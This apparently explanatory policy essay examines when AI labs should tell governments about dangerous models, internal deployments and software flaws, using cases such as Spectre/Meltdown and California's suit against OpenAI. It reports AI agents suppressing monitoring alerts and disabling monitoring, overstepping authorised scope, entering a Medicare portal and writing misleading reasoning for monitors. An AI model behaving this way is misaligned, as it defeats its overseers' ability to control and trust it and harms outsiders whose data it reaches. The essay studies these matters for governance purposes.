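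The episode is a useful warning because the company in the story never breaks its word. If British officials asked whether it was keeping its promise, it would truthfully say yes. Like other literally true answers meant to mislead, this would benefit the company in the same way as a lie.

A scenario can't show how likely any of this is, and the British might have asked better questions. But the loophole is easy to find in real arrangements. For example, the 30-day window in the American executive order never starts for a model that stays inside the company.

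In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, gave the fullest account of why internal use matters. It expects labs to use their best models first on AI research, where the models are most valuable to them. If a model has goals its developers didn't intend, it could then influence how they train and supervise its successors. And if the research speeds up enough, a company could gain decisive capabilities before anyone outside notices. The report recommends that labs write policies on who and what may use an internal model, set up bodies to oversee this, and share key facts with selected outsiders, including governments. It also points out that other dangerous industries have to follow rules long before a product reaches the market. For example, a laboratory that works with a lethal pathogen has to follow biosafety rules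 even if it never plans to sell it.

Much of this was a forecast when Apollo wrote, but there is now more evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This shows that a lab can lose track of what its own models are doing while no customer has access to them, though it doesn't show that the agents had harmful goals.

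A government can close the gap by replacing "before deployment" in the agreement with more specific triggers. It could ask for notice before staff outside the testing team can use the model, before the model does substantial work on training its successor, or before it runs for long periods with internet access and nobody watching. A lab would know when any of these was about to happen. The Hugging Face attack shows that even this approach has limits, because OpenAI was still evaluating the models. An agreement would also have to cover tests in which a lab removes the safeguards from a model that can hack.

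### Why a lab might keep its plans secret

Suppose the lab in the hospital example plans to start using its hacking model for its own research next month. The lab has three serious reasons not to tell its home government.

The government might seize the model. Pentagon officials considered using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic over two contract terms, so seizure is plausible for a model that can break into foreign hospital networks. The government might instead press the lab to hand the model over before the safety tests are finished, because an official with an urgent problem will tend to see the remaining tests as a formality. The news might also set off a race. If officials learn that a model can do much of a lab's research, they may pay other labs to catch up, and a foreign government that hears of it may rush its own programme.

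The first two worries are about particular offices, so they are good reasons to keep the plan from a military customer but weaker reasons to keep it from a safety tester or a cleared legislative committee, unless those bodies pass on everything they hear. Secrecy may also make seizure more likely in the end. A government that learns of a hidden programme through a leak has a much better excuse to take it over than one that knew from the start and had a chance to object.

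The worry about a race is harder to answer because the dangerous information is that the plan works. Even a briefing without technical details would reveal that the lab considers the model good enough for the plan.

On the other hand, if a developer keeps a planned deployment secret, nobody outside the company can check it. The people judging whether the model is safe to use also want to use it, and their colleagues have the same deadlines and own shares in the same company. Governments also need time to prepare. If a cyber-defence agency learns of the model only after it has escaped, it has missed the chance to get hospitals to upgrade their systems sooner.

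Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led the work on *AI 2027*, thinks secrecy is wrong even when the people involved mean well. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argues that secrecy makes losing control of an advanced system more likely, because only a small group inside the company can look for mistakes, and most of the scientists who might spot them don't know the system exists. He also argues that it concentrates power in the few people who do know.

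Kokotajlo's argument is mainly for telling the public, and a private briefing for the White House would do little to address his concern. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the home government knows, but this only somewhat enlarges the group keeping the secret. The argument therefore supports telling several bodies that can disagree with each other. It is less convincing about when to disclose and in how much detail, since publishing everything would also tell thieves what to steal and from whom.

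In *Racing Through a Minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, suggests "selective information sharing". A careful developer would widely share what helps others avoid accidents, such as ways to test whether a system is safe, but would share what mainly helps others build dangerous systems only with people it trusts to be careful. For the lab with the hacking model, that means giving the testing office its start date, test results, containment measures and the conditions under which it would stop. It can withhold the training method and the weights.

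The distinction isn't always this clear. A good test of hacking ability is also a good way to train a model to hack, and a company that chooses who receives its information will be tempted to call its critics careless. But most of what a government needs to prepare for an internal deployment is on the safer side of Karnofsky's line. The lab can reasonably give that information to a tester and a legislative committee a few weeks before the deployment starts, even if it hasn't yet decided whether they could be trusted with the model.

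### Models that nobody can safely use

In the cases discussed so far, the lab has held back things that some users could handle safely. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This case is different because OpenAI's decision didn't depend on distrusting anyone.

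More such cases may exist. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They say many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. In tests, some models have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders want to keep future models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a journalist, so the report is better evidence that the debate is happening than of how many employees are on each side.

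A government asking for such a model might argue that it has isolated networks, experienced security staff and problems more important than any customer's. The isolated network is the best of these arguments, but OpenAI's sandbox was supposed to be isolated too. On a classified network, the developer, who best understands how the model misbehaves, may be unable to watch it or shut it down, as Anthropic was with Claude Gov.

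A model that oversteps its instructions is more dangerous when its mission is important. If it oversteps once in 10,000 tasks, an agency that gives it 50,000 tasks a day would have to deal with about five oversteps a day, and some might be on foreign networks where a mistake looks like an attack. The lab should refuse to supply such a model to any government, including its home government, because an exception would show that it objected to the customers rather than the risk.

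If a lab considers a model unsafe, testing is the only government use of it that makes sense. Government testers could study the model inside the lab's own containment, with the lab's staff able to stop it. They could also check whether the danger is real, since a lab could call a model unsafe when it is merely too expensive to run or when the lab would rather keep the advantage for itself.

A lab that wants officials to accept its refusal to share a model it considers unsafe for everyone should tell them which uses it still allows itself, and under what controls. As Anthropic's spokesperson conceded to Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." According to Mills, one of the company's mathematicians has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that had been open for more than 150 years, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. Such work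 may be safe, because a model that does mathematics with few tools and close supervision has little opportunity to do harm. But a lab can't credibly tell a government that a model is unsafe for everyone while its own staff let it run unattended.

A government that will never get the model still needs to know that it exists. The model could escape, as OpenAI's did in July, and harm people who aren't the lab's customers. Rivals may be a few months behind and less careful, in which case officials need that time to prepare defences or write rules. Legislators may also want a say in whether training should continue, and they can't have one if they learn of the problem from the news. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that, after the Axios article, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz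 called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year.

Those employees have some legal protection if they go to officials instead of reporters. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A lab can't stop them from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. The protection doesn't cover telling an allied government.

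Telling officials about a dangerous model is risky, because some will take "too powerful to release" as a reason to want it. The lab can reduce this risk by describing the model's failures without boasting about its abilities. Officials will be less tempted by "It ignored its limits in these tests, and we don't know how to stop it" than by a list of what the model can break into, and the failures are what they most need to hear about.

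### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, notified the Australian government on 10 September and apologised in October.

OpenAI told Australian officials about the access 72 to 101 days after it happened, depending on which day in June it occurred. Until then, officials couldn't check what the agent had read, close the way it got in, or decide what to tell patients. OpenAI took at least a month to detect the access, then another 10 to 40 days to report it.

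The reporting laws would have done little about either delay. Their incident deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors badly gets more time. The Australian incident also caused no known death or injury, so neither California's 15-day deadline nor New York's 72-hour deadline would have applied. If they had, OpenAI would have met California's only if it discovered the incident on or after 26 August, and would have missed New York's by at least a week. The European code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach fits better, but the portal was not European, and the code may not cover a model still in testing.

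A report to California might not have reached the Australian government anyway. SB 53 lets the state pass incident reports to its own legislature and governor, state agencies and the federal government, but doesn't list foreign governments. New York's office can send reports to "other governmental entities" as it sees fit, which might include foreign governments.

OpenAI may have had a good reason to wait. When a lab runs large numbers of agents, it can take weeks to work out from the logs what one of them did, and a false alarm about medical records would frighten people needlessly. But that is a better reason for a cautious first message than for silence. Both state laws allow a lab to report early and amend the report later. OpenAI could have done the same with Australia by naming the portal and the dates and promising to send other details when it had them.

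The usual worries about sharing with a government barely arise here. Australia needed to know which of its own files an outsider had opened, not to receive the model, the weights or a new way to break into computers. That need would outweigh any doubts about its intentions or its ability to keep secrets. If the lab in the hospital example found that its model had strayed into a real hospital's network during testing, it should tell the hospital and that country's government within a day or two, even if it has no agreement with them.

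### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, including the one in Australia. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the suit claims unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition claim is based partly on the allegation that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models. Public nuisance in California means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is brought under SB 53 or rests on a missed reporting deadline, which is consistent with how little the law required OpenAI to report.

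The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of withholding information from state investigators. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is the company's own count of lost control, not a count of confirmed attacks on outsiders.

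OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. Its spokesperson told CBS News, for *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the company's response to the attack was "extensive and transparent". OpenAI has published technical reports on the attack, which is more than the law required. But the state's complaint is mostly about the other 80 incidents, and a company that is open about a well-known attack may still have been guarded about those. No court has ruled on these claims.

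The attorney general could still bring reporting into the case. Unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice, so if the state found a breach of SB 53, it might count as one. He is seeking $2,500 per defendant for each violation of that law. If the court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000, though it might count violations differently. Orders to change how OpenAI tests its models or to give up profits would matter far more.

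Other states want information too, including Pennsylvania, which joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from OpenAI after the attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI had "released", although the company had been testing it internally. If a state's chief lawyer can call internal testing a release, a lab shouldn't assume that its partner governments understand "deployment" the way its own lawyers do.

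The obvious reform is to require labs to report every serious loss of control, even if no one was hurt. California would then have learned of the 80 incidents as OpenAI found them, instead of getting only the number during an investigation. But a lab that gets sued over the incidents it has to report has a reason to look less hard for them. Legislators could weaken that incentive by fining labs for late reports and poor monitoring, and by barring the state from using promptly filed reports as evidence against the labs that filed them.

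## What a delay gains and what it costs

A lab that has decided to tell a government about a danger can still choose to wait. In the hospital example, it might wait until the operating system's maker has written a patch, so that a careless or untrustworthy agency would do less harm if it leaked or misused the information. But criminals may find the flaw in the meantime, and hospitals can't prepare for an attack that nobody has warned them about.

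### A rule for a single disclosure

It is easier to start with whether to tell an office at all, and to add time afterwards. A simple rule is to tell the office if

chance of defensive use × harm prevented > (chance of misuse × harm from misuse) + (chance of a leak × harm from a leak)

The rule is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. One unit of harm is a thousand cancelled hospital appointments, or anything else the lab considers equally bad.

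| Term | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of defensive use | Probability that the office uses what it learns to protect computers | 0.6 |
| Harm prevented | Harm that this protection avoids, compared with the lab staying silent | 100 |
| Chance of misuse | Probability that the office uses the flaw to attack or spy in ways the lab objects to | 0.1 |
| Harm from misuse | Harm to the people it attacks or spies on | 200 |
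| Chance of a leak | Probability that an outsider gets the information from the office before the repair | 0.05 |
| Harm from a leak | Extra harm that the outsider can then do | 300 |

With these numbers, the expected benefit of telling the office is 0.6 × 100 = 60 units. The expected harm is 0.1 × 200 = 20 units from misuse and 0.05 × 300 = 15 from leakage, which leaves a net expected benefit of 25 units.

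The answer reverses if the lab trusts the office less. After subtracting leakage, 45 units of benefit remain, and the expected harm from misuse exceeds that benefit once the probability of misuse is above 45 ÷ 200 = 0.225.

Suppose the lab puts that probability at 0.3. Giving the office full details would then lose 15 units (60 − 60 − 15). The lab could instead warn the office that the operating system has a serious flaw, without sharing the working method. The office couldn't write a patch, but it could watch for intrusions and get hospitals to disconnect what they don't need, which might prevent 40 units of harm instead of 100. The office would have to find the flaw itself before it could attack anyone, so the chance of misuse might fall to 0.05. A thief would get only a hint, which could lead to perhaps 60 units of harm. The warning would then gain 0.6 × 40 − 0.05 × 200 − 0.05 × 60 = 11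 units, so the lab should give it.

Sharing full details is sometimes better than giving only a warning. For the more trustworthy office in the table, full details gain 25 units, while a warning would gain at most 24 − 3 = 21 even if it carried no chance of misuse.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule leaves out rights. Under it, a large enough benefit to one country's hospitals would justify letting that country's spies read any number of foreign patients' records, but many people would say those patients have a claim that a larger benefit to others doesn't override. The rule also leaves out legitimacy. If a legislature has required labs to report a flaw like this one, a lab can't excuse its silence by showing that its own sum came to −15.

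The rule also treats misuse and leakage as separate risks, although offensive use makes an exploit harder to keep secret. Suppose the chance of a leak is 3% if the agency doesn't misuse the flaw and 23% if it does. With a 10% chance of misuse, the overall chance of a leak is still 5%, so the answer in the table doesn't change. But the answer now changes when the chance of misuse reaches about 19.6%, because a higher chance of misuse also raises the chance of a leak.

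The worst problem is probably false precision, since nobody can measure an agency's chance of misusing a flaw to the nearest percentage point. If the lab puts the chance of defensive use at 0.4 to 0.7, of misuse at 0.05 to 0.25, and of a leak at 0.02 to 0.1, the result is anywhere from −40 to +54.

The lab can still use the calculation to decide which estimate to improve. In the example, each additional percentage point of leakage lowers the result by 3 units, each point of misuse lowers it by 2, and each point of defensive use raises it by 1. A lab with time for one more question should therefore ask how the office stores its secrets rather than how eager it is to help.

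### How often someone else finds the same flaw

How much harm a delay does depends heavily on rediscovery, which is when someone else independently finds the same flaw. Two studies in 2017 estimated how often this happens, and their results were quite different.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the RAND study by Ablon and Andy Bogart that found zero-days last about seven years on average, also measured how often someone else found and disclosed the same flaws. It used data on 207 exploits from a private research group, covering 2002 to 2016, and treated the group as a stand-in for a nation state. Ablon and Bogart divided the period into intervals. At the end of each, they removed the group's secret flaws that someone else had found and made public, then carried on with the rest and any new ones. The median share lost was 0.87% for 90-day intervals and 5.7% for one-year intervals. Over the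 whole 14 years, the share lost was 40%.

These figures are probably too low, because the study compared one private collection with public knowledge. If a rival spy agency had found the same flaw and kept quiet, the study would have counted the secret as safe. Ablon acknowledged that comparing several private collections would have been better.

Exploits in the same data also seem to have lasted less time than a rate of 5.7% a year would suggest. A quarter of them lasted less than about 18 months, which is equivalent to a steady loss of 17% a year. Some of those losses weren't rediscoveries, because software upgrades made some exploits obsolete (The Intercept, 2017). The same article reports that severe flaws were no more likely than minor ones to disappear quickly, so the lab can't use the hospital flaw's severity to predict how long it will stay secret.

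Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public bug records instead. They collected 2,679 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL, nearly all of high or critical severity. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered, ranging from 3.5% for OpenSSL, for which they had only 57 flaws, to 21.9% for Android. Most rediscoveries happened quickly. Within three months of the first report, someone else had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones.

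An earlier version of the study put the rate at 15% to 20% a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. The authors lowered their figures after discovering that Google's automated testing had produced some of the apparent duplicates in the Chrome records. The revised figures may still be too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out. For example, two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. But some finders may not have been independent, since researchers look for flaws where they see others finding them.

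The studies differ partly because they looked at different flaws. RAND's came from people who wanted working attacks, and probably included more that were hard to find. Harvard's came from anyone who reported one, and many may have been easier to find. Evidence about the flaws the NSA itself held would be more useful, but there is little of it. Herr and colleagues note that somebody had already found and patched one of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers leak, and they rightly warn against reading much into such a small sample.

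The low RAND figure mattered to the debate over government stockpiles. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observed that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose. By the same reasoning, a lab could keep a flaw from governments for years at little risk. A warning would also be less valuable, because a patch prevents little harm if no attacker would have found the flaw.

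### How long a lead over other models lasts

Both studies cover a time when people did most of the searching for flaws, with help from programs that feed software junk data until it crashes. A lab that found the hospital flaw with a model in 2026 has different competitors in that search. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an onslaught of critical flaw disclosures that October, which people were calling "Black October".

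A lab's secret may therefore last only until other models catch up. Open-weight models are the most worrying of these, because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This estimate treats an open model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI thinks the real lag may be longer, partly because labs don't always release their best models.

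The lag on hacking looks similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, performed about as well as a closed model from February on short hacking tasks and about as well as one from the previous November on long simulated attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found its hacking ability similar to that of a closed model from February. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index and found a somewhat longer lag for the later GLM-5.3.

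None of these results shows how soon open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April, and AISI warns against using its figures that way. On a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21%, against 57% for Mythos Preview. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to reach Mythos's level in six to twelve months. The first took about three months. SC Media also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 beat Mythos Preview on the same kind of test in July. A rival lab can monitor its users, so its model is less alarming than an open one with the same ability. But another company, and perhaps its government customers, could find the hospital flaw well before criminals with a downloaded model can.

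### Three months of silence under two assumptions

Suppose the lab considers staying silent for three months. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds the flaw in that time is 1 − 0.943^0.25, or about 1.5%. Now suppose instead that the wait until someone finds it averages four months, like the lag between models, and that the risk is the same every day. The chance is then 1 − e^(−3/4), or about 53%. The same calculation for other delays gives:

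| Assumption | Lost in six weeks | Lost in three months | Lost in five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.7% a year | 0.7% | 1.5% | 25% |
| Average wait of seven months | 18% | 35% | Over 99.9% |
| Average wait of four months | 29% | 53% | Over 99.9% |

The lower rows could, however, be badly wrong in either direction, because they are based on the lag between models and not on a measured rediscovery rate. After an open model catches up, somebody still has to use it to search this operating system, and it still has to find this flaw among millions of lines of code. The attacker may also pick another flaw and never look for this one. If no other model could find the flaw before month four, the true loss at three months would be close to zero, because the risk would arrive all at once instead of building up daily.

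But older models may be able to find some flaws from the start. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that AISLE, a security company, gave eight models the code in which Mythos had found a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. All eight, including a small model that costs 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments), detected the flaw. They had a large advantage because AISLE had already picked out the few relevant lines. Results on a second flaw, in OpenBSD, were mixed, and one model classified the code as sound.

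AISLE's experiment suggests that a lab's warning can be risky even without details if it names the faulty component, because a cheap model may then be able to find the flaw. The lab would do better to name only the operating system, or a precaution that protects against several kinds of attack.

A lab could also replace some of this guesswork by running the best open models on the operating system many times, without hints, and counting how often they find the flaw. If they find it in 3 runs out of 100, the lab should assume attackers can find it today. If they never find it, the lab has some evidence that the flaw will stay secret until the next strong open model is released, though attackers may use better tools than the lab did.

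The chance that someone else will find the flaw reduces the value of waiting. In the original example, telling the office today gains 25 units. Suppose the maker will have a patch in three months, which would cut the expected harm from misuse and leakage from 35 units to 10. Telling the office then would gain 50 units if nobody else had found the flaw, and suppose it would gain nothing if somebody had. At RAND's rate of rediscovery, the chance that nobody else finds the flaw in those three months is 98.5%, so waiting is worth about 49 units and the lab should clearly wait. If rediscovery takes four months on average, waiting is worth about 24 units, slightly less than telling the office now.

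In this example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the chance of rediscovery reaches one half, which takes nearly 12 years at RAND's rate and about 12 weeks at the other. It is harsh to assume that a late warning is worthless, since whoever finds the flaw might report it or need weeks to build an attack. Still, a lab can't justify a long silence with figures from 2017.

### When a delay is defensible

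Waiting was worthwhile in the example only because the maker finished a patch in the meantime. A lab should therefore be able to name the task that someone will finish during the delay, such as writing the patch or checking that the attack works. "We need to think about it" justifies a few days at most. If nothing changes during the delay, the lab will face the same decision, and defenders will have less time left.

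The delay also needs an end date, because the risk of rediscovery grows over time and software projects run late. The lab should tell the government on that date even if the task isn't finished. It can limit what it shares to a warning, but it shouldn't extend the deadline on its own authority.

Somebody outside the lab should know about the delay. Silence may let the lab launch its model on schedule and avoid awkward questions from officials, so the lab is a poor judge of whether it needs another month. The software's maker isn't a sufficient check, since it may also want to keep the flaw quiet. A safety tester or a cleared legislative committee would be better. The outsider needs to know that a serious flaw exists, what the lab is waiting for and when the delay ends, but doesn't need the exploit. If the lab misses the date, the outsider can tell the government.

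Finally, the lab should decide in advance which events would make it tell the government early. Obvious triggers are an attack that uses the flaw, a report of the same flaw from someone else, a leak at the maker, or an open model that finds the flaw in the lab's own tests. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process gives its board one business day to react to an attack, and the lab can reasonably hold itself to the same deadline.

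Project Glasswing met some of these conditions. *Claude Mythos #2*, by thezvi, describes a limited release with the clear task of patching as much important software as possible before such models became common. The launch partners and more than 40 other organisations had access, so people outside Anthropic knew what the model could do. Anthropic was also discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. It promised a progress report after 90 days but expected the work to take "many months" and set no end date for the delay. An open-ended delay is much easier to accept in this case because Anthropic was delaying a public release and had already told officials about the capability.

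OpenAI's late notice to Australia is harder to defend, because officials could have started checking their own files while OpenAI finished its investigation.

### A repair that takes six weeks and one that takes five years

Suppose the maker of the hospital operating system needs six weeks to write and test a patch, which is plausible but not slow. According to a separate RAND report on the cost of maintaining cyber weapons, minor updates came every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. A maker on the slower schedule would have to issue a special update to release the patch that soon.

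The lab can meet all four conditions here. The delay gives it time to finish the patch and ends on day 42, a cleared committee knows about it, and any sign of an attack ends it early. Even if rediscovery takes four months on average, there is a 71% chance that nobody else finds the flaw in six weeks. Waiting is then worth 0.71 × 50, or about 35 units, compared with 25 for telling the agency everything today. The lab can therefore defend withholding the exploit from the agency for those six weeks.

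The lab has less reason to withhold a general warning from defenders, because hospitals also need time to install the patch. AISI describes the lag between models as preparation time for defenders, and the lab's silence uses up some of it. If an open model could find the flaw after four months, a six-week silence would leave hospitals about 11 weeks to install the patch. Before WannaCry they had just over eight weeks, and many still hadn't installed it. A warning in the first week, without the component's name, would at least let hospitals list the affected machines and plan when to switch them off for the update.

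Now suppose the repair takes five years, because the flaw is built into equipment that hospitals have to replace. Governments have set dates years ahead for migrating away from weak encryption, which suggests that it can also take years to fix. At RAND's rate, a secret has a 75% chance of staying secret for five years, so the rule might seem to favour waiting.

But the repair can't start while the lab keeps this secret. Thousands of hospitals have to budget for new equipment, manufacturers have to build it, and regulators have to approve it, and none of them will do so without a reason. That work takes five years, and all of it would remain however long the lab waited. The secret could also get out. If 20 people at the lab know it, the 0.5% yearly risk per person used earlier gives a 39% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of at least one loss over five years.

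A short delay may still be right at the start. The lab could take a few weeks to confirm the finding and work out which equipment is safe to buy instead, so that its first warning includes usable advice. It should then tell governments that the equipment needs replacing and roughly how urgently. Hospitals don't need the working method to order new machines, so the lab can withhold it until the last dangerous machine is gone, which may be long after everyone knows that the flaw exists.

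## Who is told first, next and last

A lab that has decided to give a warning must also decide in what order to tell people. If it tells everyone at once, attackers find out at the same time as the hospitals. The security industry settled on an order for ordinary software flaws long before AI could find them. Those who can repair the flaw hear first, and the public hears last. Governments have no fixed place in between, and companies have sometimes left them out.

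### How coordinated disclosure works

The industry calls this practice coordinated disclosure. The standard advice for cases with many companies is FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from an international association of incident response teams. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which runs the VINCE platform that Gold Eagle uses, publishes its own guidance and coordinates many cases itself. For the hospital flaw, the steps would be roughly these:

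1. **Finding.** The lab's model reports what looks like a way into the operating system.
2. **Validation.** People at the lab check that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is and write down how to reproduce it.
3. **Contact.** The lab sends the report to the system's maker over a secure channel, and the two agree on a timetable.
4. **Embargo.** Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret while the maker works on it.
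5. **Repair.** The maker writes and tests a patch, and warns companies that build its code into their own products.
6. **Publication.** The maker releases the patch with an advisory, and hospitals install it.

FIRST recommends a "reasonable" embargo but doesn't fix its length. The usual period is 90 days or until a patch is available, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). By default, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the first report even if no patch exists, which stops a maker from ignoring the report. An embargo makes little sense once attackers are using the flaw, because it then mostly keeps information from defenders.

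Publishing a patch is risky because it gives an attacker "a complete blueprint" for an exploit, according to Jim Reavis, who runs the Cloud Security Alliance, in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*. If several companies use the same faulty component, one company's patch can also expose the others, so they need to release their patches together. Ten companies would need 45 separate conversations to arrange this among themselves, but only ten if they went through a coordinator. FIRST therefore suggests using a coordinator when many companies are involved, and choosing a lead if there are several coordinators.

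FIRST's guidelines divide the participants into finders, makers, coordinators, defenders and users. A government agency can be any of these, but the guidelines give governments no role of their own. CERT/CC, which the US Department of Homeland Security funds, has a policy that has long allowed it to tell its sponsors and threatened infrastructure operators before publication. The US government can therefore learn of a vulnerability early if somebody brings in CERT/CC, but nobody did so in one of the largest cases of the past decade.

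### Spectre and Meltdown

On 1 June 2017 Jann Horn, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, told the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm that their processors could leak secrets. Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting the work early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its fast memory. A malicious program could use those traces to read other programs' passwords and encryption keys. Researchers named one version of the attack Meltdown and the others Spectre. Together they affected nearly every computer in use, including those of governments and hospitals.

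Google gave the chip companies its usual 90 days, then extended the deadline to 3 January 2018 and again to 9 January. But outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system, the press worked out that something was wrong with Intel's chips, and the companies published on 3 January, six days before the deadline. By then, other research teams had found both flaws independently.

Arm told its customers, including some in China, within ten days of hearing from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported later in January that Intel had told a small group of customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. The Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news. A former NSA employee told the newspaper that Beijing almost certainly knew too, because it monitors such conversations. Nobody showed that China had used the flaws.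 A similar embargo would be riskier now that China's 48-hour reporting rule applies to its computer makers.

Intel told Congress that it hadn't informed the government because it had no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws, and that it had told only companies that could help protect users. Google said it had left the decision to the chip companies, as it normally does. These reasons are better than they sounded at the time. Lenovo could update the computers it sold and Alibaba could protect its cloud servers, but no government agency could have repaired an Intel processor. Google had also reported the flaws less than three weeks after WannaCry, when companies had good reason to wonder what the NSA would do with a new flaw, though none of them mentioned this.

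Leaders of a House committee wrote to seven technology companies in January 2018 to ask how they had run the embargo and how it had affected companies outside it. At a Senate hearing that July, senators complained that Chinese firms had learned of the flaws before the US government did. Intel had told the House committee that it hadn't analysed whether the flaws could harm critical infrastructure, because it didn't think they affected industrial control systems. A government could reasonably reply that it should make that assessment itself.

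Leaving out the defenders also made the public advice worse. CERT/CC had no advance notice, and its first published recommendation was to replace the processors, which almost nobody could do. It soon recommended installing the updates instead. A few days' warning, even without a working attack, would probably have prevented the mistake.

### Why a capability is harder to disclose

The lab can report the hospital flaw to the company that makes the operating system. But if the lab's model can find flaws in almost any software, there is no equivalent company to notify, and no patch can eliminate that ability. The lab can restrict its own model, but a rival may train another with the same ability a few months later.

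The model also produces more reports than people can handle. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by late May 2026 it had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, Help Net Security reports. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Anthropic and six security firms had checked 1,752 of these, and more than 90% were real. Anthropic had reported only 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Poor AI-written bug reports had already overwhelmed many maintainers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

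The pace of fixes didn't improve much over the summer. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck tracks Anthropic's public ledger of reported flaws. In September, about five months after the launch, he counted 202 fixes out of 26,153 findings (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By November he had found 217, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). At the rate of the first five months, maintainers would need almost 13 years to repair 6,202 flaws.

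But Garrity's counts must leave out many repairs. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with the model's help. Companies with paid security teams seem to have coped much better than open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

Fixed deadlines work badly under these conditions. If a lab published every flaw after 45 or 90 days, it would expose thousands of programs whose maintainers were too busy to patch them, rather than put pressure on a company that refuses to act. The lab would do better to rank the flaws by the harm they could cause and send maintainers no more than they can handle, with a suggested fix where possible.

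Everyone who gets access to the model can also use it to find software flaws. A bank that scans its own software will probably report what it finds to the maker. An intelligence agency might put the same flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process and keep it secret. So when a lab decides who gets the model, it also influences who hears first about thousands of flaws it has never seen.

### Proposals for reporting capabilities

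*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) adapts software-flaw disclosure for AI, based on interviews with 66 experts. Under its plan, whoever finds a dangerous capability, whether the lab itself, an outside evaluator or a government tester, reports it to a coordinator, preferably in the US government. The coordinator should be technically expert, secure and impartial. It sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to defenders, including government agencies, other AI companies and, for some dangers, firms that make DNA to order.

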